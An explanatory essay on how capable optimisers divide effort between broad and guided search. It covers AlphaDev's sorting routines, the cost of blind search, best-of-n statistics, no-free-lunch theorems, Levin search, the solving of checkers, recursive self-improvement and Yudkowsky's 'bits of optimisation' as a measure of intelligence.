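# Broad search or targeted improvement: how highly capable optimisers would spend their effort

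## What the question asks

An optimiser is any process that finds options ranking high by some standard. The process may be a computer program, an engineer, a firm or natural selection, and the standard may be the length of a route, the cost of a bridge, the speed of a program or the number of surviving offspring. Almost every optimiser has far more options than it can check. It can try a great many with little guidance, or aim its effort at the few that look promising. It can also pause to improve its own method of searching. How a very capable optimiser would divide its effort matters most when it is trying to improve an AI system, since a better AI system may also be a better optimiser.

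### An example: sorting three numbers

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that the AI company DeepMind used to look for faster ways to sort very short lists. Large sorting programs call these short routines repeatedly, so saving even one instruction is worthwhile. The best human-written routine for sorting three numbers had 18 machine instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17.

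The search space is the set of candidates an optimiser could in principle consider. For a sorting routine, it is every sequence of permitted instructions up to some length, nearly all of them useless. Ullrich and Hack (2024) calculate its size in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. They allow four kinds of instruction: copy, compare, and two that copy only if the last comparison came out a certain way. Each acts on a pair of registers, the processor's slots for holding numbers. To sort three numbers they use four registers, so each step offers 4 × 4² = 64 choices. The shortest correct programs have eleven steps (17 if you include fetching the numbers from memory and putting them back), and there are 64¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, programs of that length. For four numbers, the shortest routine has 20 steps and the space holds about 10⁴⁰ programs.

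The evaluator is the test, score or judgement that ranks the candidates. AlphaDev's has two parts, correctness and speed. Correctness is easy to check for short routines. A routine with no constants can only compare its inputs with one another, as Ullrich and Hack point out, so if it sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 it will sort any three numbers. Speed is harder to assess. Mankowitz and colleagues timed routines with branches (if–else steps) on real machines, but scored those without branches by length, reasoning that shorter routines tend to be faster. A shorter routine can still be slower, even for three numbers. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) wrote a plain C++ routine that one compiler turns into 18 instructions. AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 25 and 29 per cent longer to do the same sorting on his two test processors, so an evaluator that only counted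 instructions would have ranked the slower program first. These are one researcher's timings, and with another compiler the gap shrank to 7 and 18 per cent.

A searcher also needs a way to produce candidates. Its proposal distribution gives the probability of generating each possible candidate. Choosing every instruction uniformly at random makes all programs of a given length equally likely, while guidance shifts probability toward good programs. AlphaDev does this with a neural network that takes an unfinished program and outputs a probability for each possible next instruction, along with a prediction of the finished program's score. A tree search, which looks ahead along many possible continuations, uses both to choose the next instruction. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the instructions that the tree search visited most often, so that later searches spend less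 time on unpromising continuations.

The simplest way to combine these parts is best-of-n, which generates n candidates independently and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Whether this counts as blind depends on where the candidates come from. Candidates chosen at random carry no information, but those from a trained network reflect what it has learnt, even though each is drawn without regard to earlier ones.

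### Exhaustive, undirected, broad

People who call a search "brute force" may mean that it covers everything, that it has no guidance, or just that it is large. A search can have one of these properties without the others.

An exhaustive search checks every candidate in a space. Mankowitz and colleagues ran one to show that nobody could shorten AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers. They enumerated roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with rules for skipping hopeless ones, and concluded that no correct program has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri then published two shorter ones. One has 14 instructions and contains a loop, and the enumeration may have left out loops. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, but looks up each number's position in a small table. Unless the enumeration had a bug, both programs lay outside the space it covered. A search is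 exhaustive only within a space that somebody chose, and choosing that space already takes some judgement about where the good candidates are.

An exhaustive search can also be well guided. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) describes a method that builds programs by combining small pieces into larger ones. In one example, searching in order of size finds the solution within 2,048 programs, while searching in order of height, the depth to which the pieces nest, can take about 30 million. Either order would eventually cover the whole space. Guidance can also mean skipping candidates without affecting the result. Ullrich and Hack proved in two weeks that no 19-step program sorts four numbers, although there are about 10³⁸ such programs. They could do this because their search recognises programs that do the same thing and follows up only one of them.

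An undirected, or blind, search tries candidates in an order that uses no information about which are likely to be good. It is usually done by random sampling, which seldom covers every candidate. A machine that drew a billion random programs a second would try about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year, out of the 10⁴⁰ possible programs for four numbers. Even small problems can take many tries. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports that random order needs an expected 400 million tries to find a five-instruction routine that locates the last zero in a list, over 1,000 times as many as the guided search it introduces.

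Breadth depends on how many candidates a search tries and how much they differ. If ten thousand AI agents each follow a lead suggested by earlier experiments or an expert, their search is both broad and directed, because knowledge of the problem or the results so far guided the choice of every candidate. A search can also be more or less directed. AlphaDev's developers compared it with a variant that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps only those that improve the score. The variant is partly directed because it builds on past results, but it hasn't learned which changes are worth trying. In the worst case, the variant searched 31 trillion programs, compared with 12 million for AlphaDev.

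Counts like these need some care, because some candidates are much cheaper to try than others. When DeepMind started the random-change variant from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the branchless routines for three, four and five numbers with less computation, even though for three and five numbers it tried orders of magnitude more programs. Search efficiency is therefore the quality of result per unit of computation, time, data or money. (One way to put a number on the quality is bits of optimisation, which measure how rare so good a candidate is in the space.)

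Narrowing a search saves time but can discard the best solution. Ullrich and Hack's program can drop an unfinished sorting routine if it leaves too many orderings unsorted compared with the best routine one step shorter. The search for a routine that sorts four numbers took 763 seconds at a lenient setting and 2.4 seconds at the strictest. But for three numbers, where they could list all 5,602 of the shortest routines, the strictest setting keeps only 222. That is enough for someone who wants any shortest routine, but the fastest of them may be among those discarded.

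### Finding an answer or improving the searcher

So far the optimiser has spent all its effort looking for a sorting program. It could instead spend its next hour improving the search procedure. It might train the network better or, in a system based on a language model, rewrite the harness. The harness is the code around the model that controls its tools, memory and search, and engineers can change it without retraining the model. An hour spent this way doesn't produce a sorting program, so it helps only if it improves later searches.

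*Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* shows that the savings a deep-learning system had found in routines for sorting up to eight numbers are all instances of one general pattern for removing instructions. A programmer who knows the pattern can check whether it applies, and should need far fewer tries than a searcher who has to come across each case separately.

Whether to search broadly is a separate choice from whether to work on the searcher, because a system can look for a better searcher through either broad or targeted search. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes both approaches. A program could run through every possible piece of source code up to some length and adopt one that it can prove to be an improvement. In theory this finds a superior version if there is one, but nobody has the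 computing power to do it. Alternatively, a program with enough scientific competence could engineer and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy also separates improvement from growth. Almost any system does better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying them is only growth, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory would count as improvement.

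One optimiser can also contain or produce another, which makes it easy to lose track of which one has improved. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses training procedures that search for a model that does well and find one that is itself an optimiser. The word has a narrower meaning in that literature. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, reserves it for models that search internally using an explicit objective, which would exclude natural selection. AlphaDev was designed with layers of this kind. Training adjusts the network, the network and the tree search look for programs, and DeepMind's engineers chose the training method, which AlphaDev could not change. As it trained, AlphaDev got better at searching for programs but not at building systems that search.

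### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems carry out the next round. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the central passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasons that such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

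The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in the argument. That a machine can design a better one does not show how much better the new machine will be, or how hard the next step will be. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the explosion might not happen. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the loop may stall because it needs something the AI does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Run on itself, it might gain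 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

Present-day authors agree that the term involves a loop, but on little else. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, classified its uses in a research note. The weakest sense covers any feedback from the abilities of AI models to the making of better models, and the note lists Karpathy and Musk among those who use the term this way. This sense is so broad that it would apply if the software for training a later AI system sorted anything with the standard C++ library that now includes AlphaDev's routines. Others, such as Lambert, reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic, require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and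 develops its own successor. Clark also uses a weaker sense. Cunningham quotes him describing both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

Writers also disagree about the "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that AI systems taking over AI research is something different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends a looser reading, in which the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, agrees that repeated optimisation is not enough. An agent that edits a program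 a thousand times and then starts the next task unchanged has improved only the program. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also requires the system to get better at judging, so that later rounds face a harder test.

Autonomy and acceleration do not imply each other. Progress could slow down in a laboratory without people, if each discovery made the next one much harder, and could speed up in a laboratory full of people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their test concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half the training compute. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, with outside inputs fixed, raises the pace of further improvements by more than 1 per cent,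 including the help from more capable AI, the growth rate rises. If the pace rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls towards zero.

### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If progress in AI comes mainly from trying many ideas, each gain takes many experiments, which need computing power, so AI researchers can speed things up only as far as the supply of chips allows. Returns also fall steeply, since random sampling takes about a thousand tries on average to find a candidate in the top thousandth, and about a million to find one in the top millionth. If progress comes mainly from knowing which ideas to try, a better model gets more out of the same chips, and the feedback loop might run for some time on a fixed stock of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues list judgement as a possible bottleneck too, since AI agents might do much of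 the research but lack taste, which people would then have to supply. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, among other things, how fast returns would fall for a system that keeps getting better at choosing.

The same uncertainty affects how people read the data. In a November 2026 report commissioned by Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* answer that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities and seems to be driving them. METR is confident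 that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. Both could be right about compute, since a laboratory also uses it to run experiments and AI agents, which lets it try more candidates. If the faster pace came from trying more candidates, it should last about as long as the spending keeps growing, but if it came from choosing candidates better, it could continue after the spending levels off.

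## What blind search costs

Search spaces get large because a candidate is usually a series of choices, and each added choice multiplies the number of candidates. A design with 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰ versions, about 1.1 trillion, and ten more choices make 1,024 times as many. This growth is usually called combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help little, because one that is a thousand times as fast can cover only about ten more yes-or-no choices in the same time.

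The length of a blind search depends more on the share of candidates that are good enough than on the size of the space. If that share is p, random sampling needs 1/p tries on average. Finding the only good candidate among 2⁴⁰ takes about a trillion tries, and so does finding one of a million good candidates in a space a million times larger. Guidance that raises the chance of success per try to one in 2²⁰ cuts the average to about a million tries. On a machine that tests a million candidates a second, the unguided search takes 13 days on average and the guided one takes a second. After 1/p tries there is still a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing, and after 3/p tries a 5 per cent chance.

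A searcher can also keep a record to avoid trying the same candidate twice, but this helps only modestly. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of tries without repeats as (N + 1)/(g + 1), where N is the number of candidates and g the number of good ones. With one good candidate, the search covers half the space on average, so a perfect record halves the average number of tries. With nine good candidates, it saves only a tenth of them.

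### How good is the best of n?

Often there is no passing score, and the searcher wants the highest score it can get. The simplest case is best-of-n, with independent draws and an evaluator that makes no mistakes. The best of n draws falls below some score x only if every draw does. If a single draw falls below x with probability P(x), all n do with probability P(x)ⁿ. As Vivo (2015) explains in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*, this puts the best draw near the score that a single draw beats with probability 1/n. How high that score is depends on how quickly candidates become rarer as the score rises.

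For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a draw beats x with probability e^(−x), which equals 1/n when x = ln n. The best of n draws averages exactly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58 for large n.

For a normal distribution, the probability that a draw beats a high score x, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is close to e^(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π). The exponential changes much faster than the divisor, so ignoring the divisor and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives a rough estimate of the highest of n draws, x = √(2 ln n). This estimate shows the shape of the curve but is too high, giving 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 for a hundred, ten thousand and a million draws. A formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) fitted in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9. *Calculating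 the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws at 5.015, which by symmetry puts the highest at 2.51. The simple formula's error shrinks very slowly as n grows. Even ten billion draws reach only about 6.45 standard deviations, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, while the simple formula gives 6.8.

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier upper tail. A draw exceeds x with probability x^(−α), so the best of n draws is around n^(1/α). A smaller α means more extreme values. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) proves, for a slightly shifted version with α above 1, that the average value of the best draw is at most α/(α − 1) times n^(1/α). With α = 2, taking a hundred times as many draws makes the best one about ten times as good.

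Scores can also have a ceiling. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so the best of 99 averages 0.99, and more draws can raise that average by at most 0.01. The number of instructions in a sorting routine has a similar limit, because a correct routine needs some minimum number of them.

| Average score of the best draw | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
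|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential (multiples of the average draw) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 2 (multiples of the average draw) | 8.9 | 89 | 886 |

The gain from brute force depends on the upper tail of the distribution of idea quality, and you can learn almost nothing about that tail from a typical candidate. Two ways of generating ideas could give similar results over the first hundred draws and very different ones by the millionth. A laboratory that has tried a hundred ideas therefore has very little evidence about what a million would produce, unless it has some reason to expect a particular kind of tail.

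The value of guidance also depends on the tail. In the normal case, if better guidance raised every candidate by one standard deviation, Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula implies that just under 300 draws would do as well as 10,000 did before, and about 10,000 would do as well as a million. The more draws a search already uses, the more of them this improvement replaces. In the Pareto case, adding the average score to every candidate raises the best of a million from 886 to 887, a gain that 0.2 per cent more draws would also have achieved. A modest improvement in the typical candidate is close to worthless there, but trying more candidates or making extreme ones more common helps.

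How steeply returns to search diminish depends on the scale used to measure them. The logarithm of a Pareto score has an exponential distribution, so returns from the same search grow as a power of n if you measure, for example, the money an invention earns, and as ln n if you measure the logarithm of that money. People who disagree about whether returns diminish steeply may only be using different scales. The rarity of the best candidate roughly doubles with each doubling of n, whatever the scale.

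### No free lunch

All of this assumes that some way of guiding the search exists. A well-known theorem can seem to rule out any general one. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm is any rule that picks the next untried candidate from the candidates tried so far and their scores, and its performance c can be any function of the list of scores it has collected. Write Y(f, m, a) for the list that algorithm a collects in m tries on problem f. Then, for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, any performance measure c and any value k:

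Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

The sum runs over every possible problem, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation means that a and b perform at level k on the same number of problems. Averaged over all problems, every algorithm performs equally well, including random search and algorithms designed to seek low scores instead of high ones.

A small case shows why. With four candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Whichever candidate you try first scores 1 in eight of them. If you see a 1, those eight problems remain, and each of the other three candidates scores 1 in exactly four of them, so you have learned nothing about where to look next. If all functions are equally likely, then at every step and in a space of any size, the scores you have seen carry no information about the rest.

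In real problems, by contrast, similar candidates tend to have similar scores. A bridge with a beam one millimetre thicker is usually about as strong as before. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. For a set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any shuffling of the scores among the candidates produces another problem in the set. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of problems in the four-candidate example meet this condition, and the share shrinks rapidly as the search space grows. They also show that quite weak kinds of order are enough to break the condition. It fails if the scores of neighbouring candidates can never differ by the largest possible amount, or if the problems never have the largest possible number of local optima (candidates better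 than all their neighbours).

The average is also strange because most of the functions in it have no short description. With 2⁴⁰ candidates and scores of 0 or 1, writing down a typical function means listing every score, which takes 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes. Almost every evaluator that an engineer would write fits in a far smaller file.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorem does not imply that all problems are equally likely. He treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool. But he objects when people try to refute the theorem by arguing that simple functions are more likely, since that just assumes a different distribution over problems. He adds that showing the real world has structure does not tell you which algorithm to use. A version of the theorem still holds when one averages over all possible distributions of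 problems. An algorithm beats random search only if it fits the structure of the problems it meets, and decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) presumably produced algorithms that fit the instances its researchers cared about.

The point extends to the common-sense rule of picking whichever search method has done best so far. Wolpert shows that the corresponding rule for learning algorithms, picking the one that did best on held-out data, has no justification without some assumption about the world. Over all possible problems, picking the one that did worst succeeds just as often. He doubts that any scientist would do this, and takes this to mean that scientists share an assumption nobody has managed to write down.

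The theorem allows for an optimiser that is very good at nearly everything people want done. It rules out one that achieves this without any knowledge of the world, whether from its designers, its training or its earlier results. The theorem also counts only tries and ignores the computing time between them, so two methods that are equal by this measure can still need very different amounts of computing time.

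### Searching through every program

An optimiser that needs guidance could search for that too, by running through all possible programs until one solves the problem. The mathematician Leonid Levin published a way of doing this in 1973, as Chedid (2017) recounts in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. His method applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. Factoring a large number is an example, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

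*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. Every program is a string of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. In phase i, the search runs each program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a nine-bit program gets two. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks whether it is a correct answer and stops if it is. If no program produces a correct answer, the next phase begins, and each of these programs gets twice as many steps. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because no program is the beginning of another.

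The time bound follows from this. Suppose some program of length l would find the answer in t steps, including the check. The search gives it enough time once 2^(i−l) is at least t, which means once 2^i reaches 2^l × t. Because each phase is allowed twice as many steps as the last, all the phases up to that point add up to less than four times this amount. If the search runs all the programs side by side instead of restarting them, the bound is simply

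2^l × t.

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has thought of. The factor 2^l depends only on the program's length. If a fast factoring method exists, Levin's search is slower than it by the same factor on a ten-digit number as on one with ten thousand digits. Computer scientists who study how running time grows with the size of a problem usually ignore constant factors, and in that sense Levin's search is optimal.

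In practice, the constant accounts for almost all of the search time. If a program needs 1,000 steps and the computer runs a billion steps a second, the bound is about one second for a program 20 bits long. A 100-bit program is about a dozen characters of text, far shorter than most useful programs, and its bound is 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe.

Levin's search gives shorter programs more time, using the same proposal distribution for every problem, in which a program of length l has probability 2^(−l). The choice of programming language can add knowledge to the search, because a language with short names for useful operations makes useful programs shorter. If it shortened the 100-bit program to 40 bits, the bound would fall from 4 × 10¹⁶ years to 13 days. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin's search successfully when they used it carefully.

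Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplying constant and also covers problems for which checking an answer is slow, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. It spends 10 per cent of its time searching all possible mathematical proofs for any that show a program solves the problem correctly within a stated time. It spends another 10 per cent computing those time limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the shortest limit so far. The total time is at most five times the proven limit of the best such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to compute that limit, plus a fixed amount of time for finding the proof.

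The exponential has only moved. The fixed cost grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so a proof of 1,000 bits, which would be remarkably short, costs more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and offers his result partly as a warning about analyses that leave constants out. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is worthwhile, relies on proof search too.)

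### When to check everything

Exhaustive search is still sometimes the right choice. If the space is small, working out a cleverer method may take longer than checking every candidate. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has only 765 distinct positions. A larger space can be manageable if the test is quick and reliable, as it is for short sorting routines. Unlike random sampling, exhaustive search can also prove that something does not exist, such as a 19-step routine for sorting four numbers.

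The solution of checkers (draughts) is an example of search used to prove a result. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, announced that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, after a computation that had begun in 1989. They worked backwards from finished games to calculate the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached a position in that database, which took roughly another 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the two searches covered less than one in three million of the game's possible positions.

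They could leave out the rest because, in a two-player game, one good reply can be enough to show that a move is no improvement. If Black already has a move that guarantees a draw, and White has a reply to some other move that would hold Black to a draw at best, White's remaining replies to that other move don't matter. A standard method called alpha-beta search uses this reasoning to discard whole branches without risk of error. With b moves available at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions, which alpha-beta can reduce to about b^(d/2) in the best case. That is a huge reduction, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that even on very optimistic assumptions, alpha-beta search alone would have had to examine about 10²¹ positions, so they needed the database too.

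Schaeffer and colleagues started from a line of play that human experts considered best, and used scores from Chinook, their checkers program, to choose which positions to examine next. To build a provisional proof, they first treated any position that Chinook scored above some threshold as a win, and any it scored equally far below zero as a loss. Then they raised the threshold step by step until no estimates remained. A bad estimate could waste time but could not make the final result wrong. They present their work as evidence for search that uses little knowledge of the particular game. That is fair as far as checkers expertise goes, though the search relied heavily on the general logic of two-player games.

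Hardware mattered as well. The team finished computing the database for positions with up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years. In 2001 it recomputed the database in a month.

The proof provides a way of never losing from the normal starting position, but not always a way of winning after an opponent's mistake. In *checkers solved*, Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that working out the right result for every position would have taken decades. He described the result to the journalist Kenneth Chang as a "computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". It depends on the programs having no serious bugs, so the team checked the results for consistency and had some of the computations independently verified. But the rules of checkers fix which moves are possible, so nobody could later find a candidate from outside the space, as Neri did with the sorting routines.

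Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology. But an optimiser doesn't need to solve a game to play it well. By 1996, eleven years before checkers was proved to be a draw, the checkers program Chinook was already much stronger than any human player. It searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated who was winning.

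## Search efficiency as a measure of intelligence

Some researchers have defined intelligence as getting good results, and others as getting them without much search. These definitions lead to very different judgments of a system that succeeds by brute force. Suppose a computer examines 200 million positions before choosing a chess move, and a grandmaster facing the same position chooses the same move after examining 100. They do equally well by the first definition, but the grandmaster does far better by the second.

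### Intelligence as avoiding search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, treated search as central to the field in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that computers and people solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing what to try. Neither computers nor people have time to try everything, so for Newell and Simon intelligence is the ability to choose well what to do next.

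Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. You could guess values of X and substitute them until one works, or you could subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C. Each of these steps removes one difference between the equation you have and the form you want, so you never need to go back and try something else. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A hard problem is one that would take a great deal of search if you didn't know enough about it.

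In another of Newell and Simon's examples, someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the rest. You could try every arrangement, or you could notice that the missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one of each, so the answer is no. Newell and Simon would give high marks to a program that found this argument, but they add that it may still have had to search, because it had to find a good way of looking at the problem among many possible ones.

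By their standard, the grandmaster shows more intelligence than the computer. They report that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that playing at master level may take about 50,000 stored patterns, each linked to suitable moves. Recognising a pattern takes the place of searching. But the count of positions excludes the years spent learning the patterns.

Newell and Simon also thought brute-force chess had become a much less promising line of research, although they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That result counts against their forecast but doesn't refute their definition of intelligence, since they could still say that the machine won with less intelligence and more search.

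### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the result. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by what the optimiser prefers, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

bits of optimisation = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

An outcome in the top half scores one bit, and one in the top millionth scores about 20. If outcomes cannot be counted individually, the sizes of the two regions replace the two counts. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes dividing the score by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. "Cross-domain" means that the system can optimise efficiently in many kinds of situation, which excludes a program that only plays chess.

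If the chess position allows 32 legal moves and both players find the best one, each scores five bits. The grandmaster then scores 0.05 bits per position examined and the computer 0.000000025, a ratio of two million.

The number of bits in these figures reflects how rare a good move is, but not how hard it is to recognise. This is why even the grandmaster seems to have done worse than picking moves at random, which would hit the best of 32 in 32 tries on average. A random picker would not know when it had found the best move. As Newell and Simon point out, coming up with legal moves is easy, and chess programs search in order to judge them.

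Dividing bits by resources causes another problem, because bits are logarithmic. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion calculations, but he accepts that they may not be equally well designed. Blind search needs about 1.1 trillion tries to reach 40 bits and 1.2 × 10²⁴ to reach 80. If each calculation tests one candidate, the first mind does about as well as blind search, while each of the second mind's calculations achieves as much as about 600 billion blind guesses.

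### What the number depends on

The number of bits depends on which candidates you count. Ullrich and Hack's space of eleven-step programs for sorting three numbers contains 64¹¹, or 2⁶⁶, candidates, of which 5,602 are correct. Finding a correct one therefore counts as about 53.5 bits. If the programming language had twice as many instructions, and the new ones added no correct programs, finding the same program would count as 64.5 bits.

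Adding useless candidates to a search space can change which solver looks more efficient, even though both results gain the same number of bits and the difference between them stays the same. If one solver scores 40 bits in four hours and another scores 18 bits in two, the first leads by 10 bits an hour to 9. If the useless candidates add 11 bits to each score, the second leads by 14.5 bits an hour to 12.75.

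Many real outcomes also vary continuously, so you cannot simply count them, as a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out. You have to decide how much weight each range gets. For example, if a square's sides can be any length up to 10 metres and bigger is better, a square with nine-metre sides is in the top 10 per cent by length, which gives 3.3 bits, but in the top 19 per cent by area, which gives 2.4 bits.

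The measured number of bits also depends on the preference ordering. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Robin Hanson objected, in a comment on *Optimization*, that almost any behaviour could count as optimising some preference. Yudkowsky answered that you should attribute a preference only if it helps you predict what happens or describe it more briefly. Describing a random sequence as somebody's goal takes as many bits as describing the sequence itself, so the supposed goal explains nothing. A short goal such as "win at chess" can help predict the results of many games. A ranking still leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, so a one-in-a-million result may be only slightly better than an ordinary one.

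Finally, the measure needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened without an optimiser. Yudkowsky normally uses random selection, which can rank tasks in a strange order. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that form a pleasant song as an MP3 file. The first task has two solutions, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. The second has vastly more solutions, so it scores lower, although nearly everyone would call it harder.

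Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because people immediately think of a short program that does it. A solver that submitted random strings and learned only whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. The commenter answered that if the test gave a graded score, the first task would again be much easier than the song. Both points are right, and they show that the bits measure a task's difficulty for blind search, which can differ greatly from its difficulty for a solver that can use the problem's structure.

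Yudkowsky notes that people are impressed by a program once, when somebody writes it, whereas Deep Blue had to search afresh in every game. Counting bits game by game therefore uses a different baseline from human judgement, and gives the program credit that people would give to its programmers. He accepts that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

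### Efficient in what?

Hanson also asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Dividing optimisation power by resources was meant to address this. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that without a correction like this, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search.

In the chess example, which player is more efficient depends on whether you care about positions examined, energy or time. Suppose the computer takes one second and draws 10 kilowatts, while the grandmaster thinks for three minutes with a brain that uses about 20 watts. The computer examined two million times as many positions and used nearly three times as much energy, but it finished in 1/180 of the time.

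Preparation further complicates the comparison. If one system costs $1 million to train and then solves each puzzle for a cent, and another needs no training but spends a dollar per puzzle, the trained system becomes cheaper overall after about a million puzzles. Data and computation can also substitute for each other, so a system may look efficient because someone counted only the resource it saves.

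Hanson argued that dividing output by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs and can show how much another hour, another processor or another set of examples would add. Yudkowsky replied that economists normally compare different inputs by their market prices, which only leaves the valuation to somebody else. An optimiser may also value its inputs differently from the market, and one unusual idea cannot easily replace another.

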